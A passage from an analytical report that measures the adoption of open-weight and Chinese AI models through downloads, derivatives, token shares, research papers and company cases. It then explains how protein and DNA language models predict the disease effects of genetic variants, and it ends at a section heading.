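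|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |

China's lead over the United States among the newer models is narrow, and more than half of the downloads were of models from developers with no recorded country. Many of these developers repackage other people's models. The account lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads of the newer models, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen (4.6%) combined. A download of a repackaged copy of Qwen appears in the table under the repackager instead of Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues trace downloads back to the original developer in some of their other analyses.

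*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 language models from well-known developers and excludes image generators and most other kinds of model. Cumulative downloads of these models reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, American ones from 177 million to 723 million, and European ones from 65 million to 163 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

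The sixfold growth may be exaggerated because the method changed partway through the year. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025, but from August they added each month's raw increase, spikes included. Chinese models took the lead at almost the same time. The change applied to every country's figures, so it is unlikely to explain all of China's later lead of 428 million, but it makes the growth rates less reliable.

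Lambert and Brand also define a download more loosely than Longpre and colleagues do, as any request to the servers that hold the model files, and their data cover seven more months. These differences probably help to explain why their total for 1,500 models is close to Longpre and colleagues' total for 851,000.

Under either definition, download counts do not measure the number of users. One person may download a model many times, and a company may serve millions of customers from a single download. Repeated automatic downloads inflate the figures for small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

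Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Among large models, China's lead is therefore much less clear than total downloads suggest.

Most downloads are now of models whose training data users cannot inspect. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

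### Derivative models

A developer who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result to Hugging Face can name the original in a tag. Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derivative models. They include a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is one of their 1,500 models. They exclude copies that were only converted to run on home computers.

Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 69% in that last month, nearly the entire Chinese share. The month may have been unusual, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5 and developers tend to adapt new models soon after release. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share was at least 40%, and Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma kept about 10% each despite few new releases. The European share, mostly from Mistral, peaked at 58% in January 2024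 and then fell to 4%.

A derivative is better evidence of use than a download because someone had to work to make it. But the threshold of six downloads is low, and a hobbyist's weekend experiment counts as much as a model that a hospital relies on. Spam uploads also passed the filter in June 2024 and distorted that month's figures. More importantly, the count covers only derivatives that people publish and label. These can include models altered to remove refusals, but a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer records has good reason to keep the result private.

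### Tokens served through OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to companies that run models, so it can count the tokens each model processes. It gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten most-used open models each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

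Meta's figure is zero because no Llama model was among the top ten. Customers may still have been using Llama, since a developer whose customers spread their requests over many models can drop out of this count altogether. Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Both measures show the shift towards China, but they match less closely for individual developers, since Qwen dominates downloads and DeepSeek leads in tokens.

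These percentages compare open models only with each other, not with closed ones. Estimates of open models' share of all AI use range from 20% to about 60%. In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Mozilla, however, puts open models at "roughly a third" of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative cites the same Mozilla report for the same revenue share, but gives the usage figure as 20% of tokens.

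These estimates use different denominators.

| Share | Of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.7% Chinese | Tokens for the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| About 60% Chinese | American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | eWeek |
| 60% open | American token requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | Uren |
| About a third open | "Real-world AI usage" | Not stated | Mozilla |
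| 20% open | Tokens, total not specified | Not stated | Open Source Initiative |
| 4% open | Revenue | Not stated | Mozilla |

Timing probably explains most of the difference. Mozilla's report draws on an OpenRouter dataset of 100 trillion tokens, according to Carey's *Open Source AI Is Closing the Gap on Big Tech*. In OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some months of 2025, and averaged 13% for that year. Other open models averaged 13.7%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Open models therefore averaged about 27% in 2025, which is consistent with 20% early in the year and a third towards the end. In early July 2026, one estimate in eWeek put the Chinese share of American companies' OpenRouter tokens at 63%, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

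The 60% figures also cover only American customers, while OpenRouter's study covers customers worldwide. NeuronFeed, a little-known news site, says Mozilla's report found that open models now account for most tokens on OpenRouter, up from a third in late 2025. If that is accurate, the worldwide share rose as well.

The revenue figure belongs with the lower token shares. If open models process 20% of tokens and earn 4% of revenue, the average closed token brings in six times as much as the average open one:

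(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6.

If open models had 60% of tokens and 4% of revenue, closed models would, by the same calculation, earn 36 times as much per token. That is hard to believe as an average, because Uren cites the House committees' finding that American models cost at most 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If closed models still earned six times as much per token, open models with 60% of tokens would take about 20% of revenue. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to revenue in mid-2026.

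None of these shares covers the whole market. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so their tokens never pass through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but preferred downloads, because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models and its figures favour models that lack an API elsewhere.

Spending data suggest much narrower adoption. Of the businesses that buy AI and use the payments company Ramp, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Each company counts once, whether it sends billions of tokens or a few thousand, so a small number of heavy users could produce both the 6.1% and the 60%.

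### Open-weight models in research papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Finding a name doesn't show that a model was used, since "Solar" usually refers to the sun and many authors mention models they never used. Dunivin trained software to judge from the surrounding text whether a name refers to a model and whether the authors used it in their research. He also removed disclosures that ChatGPT helped write the paper. In cross-validation, the software's judgements about use matched the training labels 89% of the time. Most of those labels came from another language model, which Dunivin had checked against a small set labelled by hand.

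The search found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models. Papers that compare several model families usually include open ones (87.2% did in 2026), so papers that rely on a single family better reflect what researchers choose. In 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. The share using OpenAI's GPT models, almost all of them closed, fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen's share reached 22.0%, half of the open-weight total, while Llama's fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

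Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The shares for other open-weight models were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively. If Chinese researchers chose models for their openness, they should also have used Llama and Gemma more than researchers elsewhere, but they did not. Dunivin concludes that the trend reflects particular models and markets more than a commitment to open science.

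The comparison by country includes only papers whose authors' institutions Dunivin could locate, which were 77.1% of single-family papers but only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. The open-weight share is 35.8% in this smaller sample, compared with 44.0% in the full sample. The link with China could be stronger or weaker than estimated, depending on who wrote the missing Qwen papers.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find instead that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The two results may be compatible if American papers mention Qwen about as often as Chinese papers do but use it less.

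Jin and colleagues also searched American patents and found almost no references to Chinese models, although patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese technology, so patents understate its commercial use. Publication delays may also contribute, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing and most of the rise in Chinese models came in 2025 and 2026.

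In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for papers that needed a model's weights. A paper can use an open-weight model without needing its weights, for example by sending prompts to a hosted copy of Qwen. For each of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, the researchers reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. They found 258 papers that required weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. For comparison, they read 137 papers that used closed models. They then sorted the uses into eight classes.

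| Class of use | What researchers do | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Train the model further to widen its general knowledge | Always |
| Compression | Make the model more efficient | Always |
| Combination | Join models, or link text with images | Always |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models and chips perform together | Always |
| Modification | Change the model itself in other ways | Always |
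| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task or field | Mostly |
| Examination | Study the model's inner workings | Mostly |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | No |

The papers on closed models relied almost entirely on prompting, even though some APIs offer limited fine-tuning. This is good evidence that open weights make more kinds of research possible. It doesn't show how common each kind is, because the sample favours highly cited papers about a named model and misses papers that mention a model only in the methods section.

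Of the papers that needed model weights, 64% had authors at American organisations and 38% at Chinese ones, with some papers counted under both. The sample ends in 2024, before most of the rise in Chinese models, and only 17 of the 258 papers came from the search for Qwen. The American lead may have shrunk since then.

### Three American companies and private hosting

Two committees of the US House of Representatives, which have powers that researchers lack, began asking companies in April 2026 for documents and briefings about their use of Chinese models. In their report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) conclude that American businesses already use these models widely but that much of the use is hard to track. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

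Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer.

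Anysphere built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after release (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). It has since told the House committees investigating its use of Chinese AI that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). It may also have another reason, since SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops the competing Grok models.

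These cases are good evidence that large companies use Chinese models for everyday work, because the companies supplied the details themselves. They can't show how common this is, because the committees' Republican chairmen were investigating a danger they already suspected and chose companies that suited the inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report describes the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

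The cases also show how a company can use an open model heavily yet barely appear in the public data. The table applies the counting rules of *The ATOM Report* and OpenRouter to four examples.

| Example | Downloads | Published derivatives | OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test script fetches a small Qwen model 50 times a day for a year | 18,250 | 0 | 0 |
| A company downloads Qwen once, fine-tunes it and answers 80,000 customers a day | 1 | 0 | 0 |
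| A student fine-tunes Qwen and uploads a version that ten people download | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A start-up sends all its requests to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter | 0 | 0 | All |

The company in the second row would also be missing from scientific papers unless its staff published research on the model, and from Ramp's figures for model-serving platforms if it ran the model on its own machines. Longpre and colleagues' limit of one download per user per day would cut the test script's total to 365, but no filter can show that the company's single download leads to 80,000 exchanges a day.

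A rough calculation suggests how much use could be missing. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries takes 2,000 tokens, an assumed figure that does not come from Airbnb, the total is 500 million tokens a day, or about 0.18 trillion a year. That is only 0.2% of the 100 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's study, so adding Airbnb alone would hardly change the shares. About 550 companies with similar workloads would process 100 trillion tokens a year, but there are no public data on how many such companies exist.

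## How language models predict the effects of genetic variants

CSET's review of research papers found that scientists use open weights to adapt models and study how they work. Biologists also use open weights to judge whether a change in a person's DNA is likely to cause disease. In *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model*, Brandes, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used ESM1b, a model whose weights Meta had published, to score all of the roughly 450 million possible swaps of one amino acid for another in human proteins. Such scores are accurate enough to help doctors reach a diagnosis, but they are wrong too often to be relied on alone.

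### Variants and their uncertain meaning

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most of the genes discussed here contain the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA, cuts out some parts and joins the rest (a step called splicing), and then builds a chain of amino acids from the result, one for every three letters of RNA. The protein's function depends on the shape into which this chain folds. A missense variant replaces one amino acid with another. Some replacements make no noticeable difference, while others stop the protein from folding or damage the site where it binds to another molecule.

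Non-coding variants lie outside the parts of DNA that specify amino acids. They can change how much of a protein a cell makes, which tissues make it, or how cells splice the RNA. They make up more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026).

Sequencing a patient's DNA is now much easier than interpreting it. Many variants are so rare that doctors cannot study large groups of people who share one, and most of them have never been tested in a laboratory. A variant without enough evidence to show whether it is harmful is recorded as a "variant of uncertain significance". Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) note in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact than earlier prediction algorithms* that these variants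 outnumber those classed as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic. Many patients therefore get no clear answer from sequencing.

Researchers have written software to predict the effects of genetic variants for decades. According to *Understanding the heterogeneous performance of variant effect predictors across human protein-coding genes* (Fawzy and Marsh, 2024), the earliest tools used tables of how readily one amino acid can replace another, or compared the same protein across species to find positions that rarely change. Language models learn similar information from far more sequences.

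### Learning from evolution

ESM1b learned from about 250 million protein sequences from all kinds of organisms. The training software hid some of the amino acids in each sequence at random, and the model gave a probability for each of the 20 possible amino acids at every hidden position. The software then adjusted the model's 650 million weights to reduce its errors, as it would when training a text model. The training data had no labels showing which mutations cause disease.

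The probabilities are informative about function because natural selection has filtered the data. An organism with a broken copy of an essential protein is less likely to survive and reproduce, so its version of the protein seldom ends up in a database. If almost every related protein has the same amino acid at a position, the alternatives were probably harmful, while a position that varies among relatives probably tolerates change. To predict hidden amino acids well, a model has to learn these patterns, including ones that depend on distant parts of the chain.

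Brandes and colleagues found signs that ESM1b had learned from the results of natural selection. It gave worse scores to variants inside a protein's known functional regions than to those outside them, and better scores to variants that are common among people than to rare ones. But selection acts on reproduction rather than on health itself, so it only weakly removes variants that cause disease late in life. A model that learns from the results of selection may therefore miss some of these variants.

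### The score

To score a missense variant, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new and the original amino acid at the changed position:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

In an invented example, the original amino acid is leucine, and the model gives it a probability of 0.60. It gives isoleucine 0.20 and proline 0.003. The scores, in natural logarithms, are:

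| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leucine to proline | log 0.003 − log 0.60 | −5.3 |
| Leucine to isoleucine | log 0.20 − log 0.60 | −1.1 |

Proline is 200 times less likely than leucine at this position, and isoleucine only three times less likely, so the change to proline is more likely to do damage. A score of zero means the model gives the original amino acid and its replacement the same probability.

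Classifying a variant as pathogenic or benign requires a cut-off on the score, which is not itself a probability of disease. Brandes and colleagues used −7.5, at which the model rates the mutant about 1,800 times less likely than the original. It correctly classified 81% of pathogenic variants and 82% of benign ones. The invented change to proline scores −5.3, so it would count as benign.

Researchers obtain the probabilities in slightly different ways. *Discovering predisposing genes for hereditary breast cancer using deep learning* used the related model ESM-1v and hid the amino acid at the variant's position before running it. Brandes and colleagues gave ESM1b the complete original sequence, so a single run produced scores for every possible change in the protein. ESM1b accepts at most 1,022 amino acids, and about 12% of human proteins are longer. Brandes and colleagues cut these into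 overlapping pieces and averaged the scores, but this can't capture interactions between amino acids that never appear in the same piece.

ESM1b can also score changes that the formula above doesn't cover. For an insertion or deletion, Brandes and colleagues added up the log probabilities of all the amino acids in the altered protein and subtracted the total for the original. Splicing lets many genes produce several versions of a protein, so they also scored single variants in different versions. About 1.8 million variants looked harmful in one version and harmless in another.

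### The main designs

The best-known tools differ in what they take as input and what they learned from.

| Tool | Input | Learned from | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM1b, ESM-1v | One protein sequence | Hidden amino acids in proteins of many species | Yes |
| EVE | Related sequences of one protein | The same protein family in other species | No |
| popEVE | Missense variants in any human protein | Other species, plus variation among people | No |
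| AlphaMissense | Protein sequence and structural context | Protein structures, plus how common variants are in people | Hybrid |
| Evo 2 | DNA | The next letter in genomes from all domains of life | Yes |
| AlphaGenome | DNA | Laboratory measurements on human and mouse cells | No |

EVE extends the older approach of comparing related sequences. For each human protein, it lines up related sequences position by position and trains a separate neural network to compress and rebuild them. It can't score positions where the related sequences are too few or too different to line up. EVE covers 84% of the amino acids in about 3,000 disease-related proteins.

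EVE has a separate model for each protein, so its scores for different genes are hard to compare. Its successor, popEVE, adds data on human variation to put all proteins on one scale. Its developers, the Marks Lab and the Dias and Frazer Group, say that sequences from across the tree of life and variation among people provide complementary information. Harvard Medical School, where part of the team works, reports that popEVE can also distinguish variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood.

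AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, builds on AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. As *AlphaMissenseR* explains, DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaMissense with "weak labels", using how common a variant is in the population as a rough guide to whether it is harmless. According to *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure*, AlphaMissense's cut-offs class 32% of all human missense variants as likely pathogenic and 57% as likely benign, leaving 11% ambiguous.

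Evo 2 works on DNA, so it can score variants inside and outside genes. According to *From rules to foundation models*, its developers trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 100,000 genomes, and it can process a million letters at once. It predicts the next letter instead of a hidden one. To score a variant, researchers compare the model's log probability for a stretch of DNA with and without the change.

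AlphaGenome also takes a million letters of DNA, but it predicts the results of experiments, such as how much RNA the cells of a given tissue make from each part of the sequence. It produces 5,930 sets of these predictions for human DNA. To estimate a variant's effect, researchers run it on the original and altered sequences and compare the predictions. Biological language models learn by predicting parts of the sequence itself, so AlphaGenome is not one, although people often mention it alongside Evo 2.

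### Tests against laboratory scans

Deep mutational scanning measures the effects of thousands of mutations in one experiment. In a typical scan, researchers put mutated versions of a gene into cells that need a working copy of the gene's protein to grow. They sequence the DNA before and after the cells grow, and the versions that have become rarer have harmful mutations. Other scans measure how well each version of the protein binds to its partner or how much of it the cell contains.

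ProteinGym, a public collection of tests, includes 217 scans covering more than 2.4 million mutants, according to *Heuristic multi-site optimization for protein sequence design using Masked Protein Language Models*. The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a tool ranks the mutants in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

By that measure, the leading tools are useful but far from perfect. *Expert-guided protein language models enable accurate and blazingly fast fitness prediction* reports that a tool called VespaG averaged 0.480 across all 217 scans, level with the best methods then available and well above ESM-2, the successor to ESM1b. Brandes and colleagues compared 43 tools on 16,049 variants in 11 human genes. ESM1b came first with 0.426 and EVE fourth with 0.418, a difference too small to matter much to a user.

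The broadest recent comparison is *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025). Livesey and Marsh tested 97 tools against scans of 207,460 variants in 36 human proteins. AlphaMissense and CPT-1 were the most consistent. The best tool for each protein had an average correlation of 0.58, but this figure is biased upward for two reasons. Livesey and Marsh picked the best tool after seeing the results, and where a protein had several sets of measurements, they used the set that agreed best with the tools overall. The choice of measurements should affect the ranking of the tools less than the absolute level of their scores.

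Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments. *Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability, Binding Regions, and Epistasis* cites measurement noise, a bias towards viral and cancer-related proteins, and scans that measure one molecular property instead of the health of the whole organism.

The models are also weak at ranking different replacements at the same position. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, measured this ability separately from the ability to tell which positions are sensitive. All the models they tested were much better at judging positions. On ranking replacements, no model in ProteinGym had an average correlation above 0.3. In the invented example, a model would be better at recognising that the position matters than at telling proline from isoleucine,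 even though the two scores seem to offer that comparison.

### Clinical labels and circularity

Doctors are more interested in whether a variant causes disease than in how it affects yeast growth, so researchers also test the tools on ClinVar, a public database of variants with clinical classifications. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

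Brandes and colleagues compared ESM1b and EVE on 19,925 pathogenic and 16,612 benign variants from ClinVar. ESM1b had an AUC of 0.905, and EVE had 0.885. When they allowed only 5% of benign variants to be wrongly flagged, ESM1b identified 60% of the pathogenic variants and EVE identified 49%. But EVE did slightly better when they calculated the AUC within each gene and then averaged the results. ESM1b's advantage is therefore in comparing variants across genes, which is useful for searching a whole genome but less useful to a doctor who already suspects a particular gene.

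Clinical labels are a fair test only for tools that were not trained on them. If a tool was trained on a variant's label, testing it on that variant measures how well it memorized the label. A tool can also gain an unfair advantage from training on other variants in the same gene. If 95% of the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a tool that has learned to call everything in that gene pathogenic will be right 95% of the time on new variants there, even though it cannot tell the harmful ones from the rest.

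Data on variant frequency can also leak the answers. Doctors may class a variant as benign solely because its frequency in a reference population exceeds 5%, so a tool that uses frequency has indirect access to many of the benign labels. Livesey and Marsh sort the 97 tools by this risk. Of these, 53 were trained on clinical labels directly or through another tool, 6 (including AlphaMissense and popEVE) had some exposure to human population data, and 38 (including ESM1b) had none.

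Most of the tools were trained on clinical labels, but those tools came first on only 7 of the 36 laboratory scans. *Deep generative models of LDLR protein structure to predict variant pathogenicity* found a similar pattern in a gene that affects cholesterol. PolyPhen-2, which was trained on clinical labels, was one of the two best tools on ClinVar but among the weakest at predicting how well cells took up LDL cholesterol in the laboratory. EVE did well on both. Livesey and Marsh found that, among tools not exposed to human data, rankings on laboratory scans closely matched rankings on clinical labels, which is good evidence that the scans measure something relevant to patients.

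The labels can also be wrong. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies have no pain phenotype in UK Biobank* reports that mutations doctors associate with severe pain disorders showed no such effect among participants in a large British health study.

New mutations, which a child has but neither parent carries, provide a harder test. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* compared 3,400 such mutations from children with developmental disorders with 113 from controls. The best tool, popEVE, had an AUC of 0.79, and the paper's own FuncVEP models reached 0.78 and 0.77. On a second set, from children with neurodevelopmental disorders, the leading tools reached only about 0.65. These numbers understate the tools' accuracy, because the test treats every mutation in an affected child as the cause of the disorder and some are bound to be harmless.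 But the test is closer to clinical practice than one based on variants that experts have already been able to classify.

### Tests of DNA models

Evo 2's broad training has not made it the best tool for every gene. An Nvidia director quoted in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains of life* says that it "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". *Beyond the Black Box* independently tested it on ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood vessel disorder. The 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.797 on 309 labelled variants. On the 39 variants that several tools had all scored, AlphaMissense had an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.847 for CADD and 0.828 for REVEL, both older tools, and 0.708 for Evo 2.

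Only 11 of the 39 variants were benign, so this comparison can't establish a general ranking, and the larger version of Evo 2 might have done better. Still, the result fits a wider pattern described in *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*. When variants are rare or act only in certain cell types, DNA language models without extra training often do worse than methods that compare species directly.

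AlphaGenome has the strongest published results on non-coding variants. Avsec and colleagues compared it with the best outside model on each of 26 tests of variant effects, and it matched or beat that model on 25. In one example, it correctly predicted which part of the gene DLG1 cells would skip during splicing because of a four-letter DNA deletion found in a patient sample.

Many of AlphaGenome's wins were narrow. On ClinVar variants that lie deep inside non-coding stretches or don't change the amino acid, it scored 0.66 to the specialist tool Pangolin's 0.64 on a measure of how well a model finds harmful variants with few false alarms. Pangolin scored higher on a laboratory test of splicing, 0.54 to 0.51. AlphaGenome's gain was clearer in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, where its AUC was 0.80, up from 0.75 for the previous best model. It was much worse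 at predicting the size of the change. Across 17,675 variants, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50 with the direction included and 0.10 for size alone.

AlphaGenome did less well in an outside test. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured which variants changed the activity of short pieces of DNA. AlphaGenome's predictions of gene expression had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The laboratory method tests DNA outside its natural position in the genome, so the model may have predicted something somewhat different from what the experiment measured. Avsec and colleagues list regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from its gene and differences between tissues as unsolved problems.

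### Gain of function, genes and ancestry

A low score means that a change is unusual in evolution, but doesn't show whether the protein has lost its function or gained a harmful one. Some diseases come from proteins that work too well or do something new, and the gain-of-function mutations behind them can receive normal scores. *Phenotypic pleiotropy of missense variants in human B cell confinement receptor P2RY8* compared ESM1b's scores with laboratory measurements of a receptor on immune cells. The scores correlated with the loss of the receptor from cells (0.586), but did not reliably separate gain-of-function variants from those that behaved normally.

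The opposite error occurs when losing a protein's function does no harm. Gain-of-function variants in the gene CPA1 are associated with inflammation of the pancreas, while variants that only weaken the protein's activity are typically benign. *Making sense of missense* reports that AlphaMissense often called the weakening variants pathogenic. The model may have been right that these variants damage the protein, but that damage is irrelevant to the disease.

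Brandes and colleagues tried a partial remedy for insertions and deletions by treating any large change in the protein's probability, including an increase, as suspicious. This raised the AUC only from 0.869 to 0.874. More data on the direction of the effect would probably help more than a different formula.

Accuracy also varies widely between genes, so a model with good average accuracy can still be unreliable for a particular patient's variant. In Livesey and Marsh's comparison, the best correlations were around 0.8 for some proteins and 0.3 for others. AlphaMissense did poorly on IRF6, a gene in which harmful variants can cause cleft lip. When researchers tested 37 variants in zebrafish that lacked the gene, 18 worked normally, but AlphaMissense classified 15 of those as pathogenic, along with all 19 of the others. Its predictions therefore gave almost no information about which variants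 were safe.

For some genes, laboratory scans predict which variants are harmful better than models do. *Deep mutational scanning quantifies DNA binding and predicts clinical outcomes of PAX6 variants* found that four scans of PAX6, a gene needed for eye development, had AUCs between 0.885 and 0.954. EVE, ESM-1v and a similar tool ranged from 0.811 to 0.886, though the best tools trained on clinical labels did slightly better than the scans on average. The same paper cites research in which a scan of BRCA1, a breast-cancer gene, outperformed every computational predictor. But scans cover only a small fraction of genes, and *Structural distance to the tRNA-synthetase binding interface predicts pathogenicity but is captured by AlphaMissense and EVE* points out that they can miss harmful variants if laboratory conditions differ too much from those in the body.

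Gaps in human population data can make predictions less accurate for people of some ancestries. A harmless variant that is common in a poorly sampled population may look rare in a database, so doctors lack the main evidence that it is benign. A tool that learns from the same database could mistake the variant for a harmful one. Jonathan Frazer, who helped to develop popEVE, says in BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis* that the model "helps fix that imbalance". He is describing his own model, which also uses human population data, so the claim needs an independent test on patients from the affected groups.

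ESM1b uses no data on variant frequency, so this bias can't enter its scores in the same way, though it can still affect the clinical labels researchers use to test the model. AlphaGenome outperformed competing models on tests of DNA accessibility in people of both African and European ancestry, but it could still be less accurate for one group than for the other.

### Larger protein models stop improving

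Larger protein models do not always predict the effects of variants better, although Brandes and colleagues expected them to improve with more weights and data, as text models usually have. Hou and colleagues ran six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion weights, on 154 ProteinGym scans. The version with 650 million weights did better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. On PTEN, one of the most thoroughly studied proteins, the best version had only 150 million weights. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for both the smallest and largest versions.

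Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. A larger model is better at predicting hidden amino acids, so it gives the original amino acid a higher probability. In an extreme case, a model that gives the original 0.999 at every position and divides the remainder equally among the other 19 amino acids cannot rank mutations, because every mutation in the protein scores −9.9. A model that has learned nothing cannot rank them either, because it gives all 20 amino acids 0.05 and every mutation scores zero. Across the scans, performance peaked when the typical probability of the original was about 0.3, and in that range all sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well.

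EVE does not show this pattern. Its probabilities come from relatives of the protein, so a high probability is a more reliable sign that evolution has conserved a position. Among the 10% of positions to which EVE gave the highest probabilities, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM-2 model's top 10%.

Other research suggests that further scaling would do little to improve performance on this task. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) took predictions from each successive layer of ESM-2 and found that, in versions with at least 650 million weights, the later layers improved them only slightly. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared 14 models trained the same way on yearly editions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Their performance on ProteinGym rose and fell from year to year without steady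 improvement.

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that protein models remain undertrained and further scaling can improve them substantially. Much of the conflict comes from using different measures. The review relies largely on how well models predict hidden amino acids, the task they are trained on. Hou and colleagues agree that larger models do better at this and at modelling structure. The improvement does not carry over to ranking mutations. Some disagreement remains even about the training task, because *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that training reached a plateau whatever the size of the model or dataset.

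A developer with a thousand times an outsider's computing power would gain little at predicting variant effects by training a larger model of the same kind. This limit makes it easier for outsiders to use good models. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 650 million weights takes up 1.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a consumer graphics card.

Adding different information looks more promising. AlphaMissense uses protein structure, and Lafita, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Protein Language Models with Deep Mutational Scanning improves Variant Effect Prediction*, trained protein models further on the results of laboratory scans of mutations. Predictions improved consistently, both for proteins held back from training and for ClinVar variants.

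### Use in diagnosis

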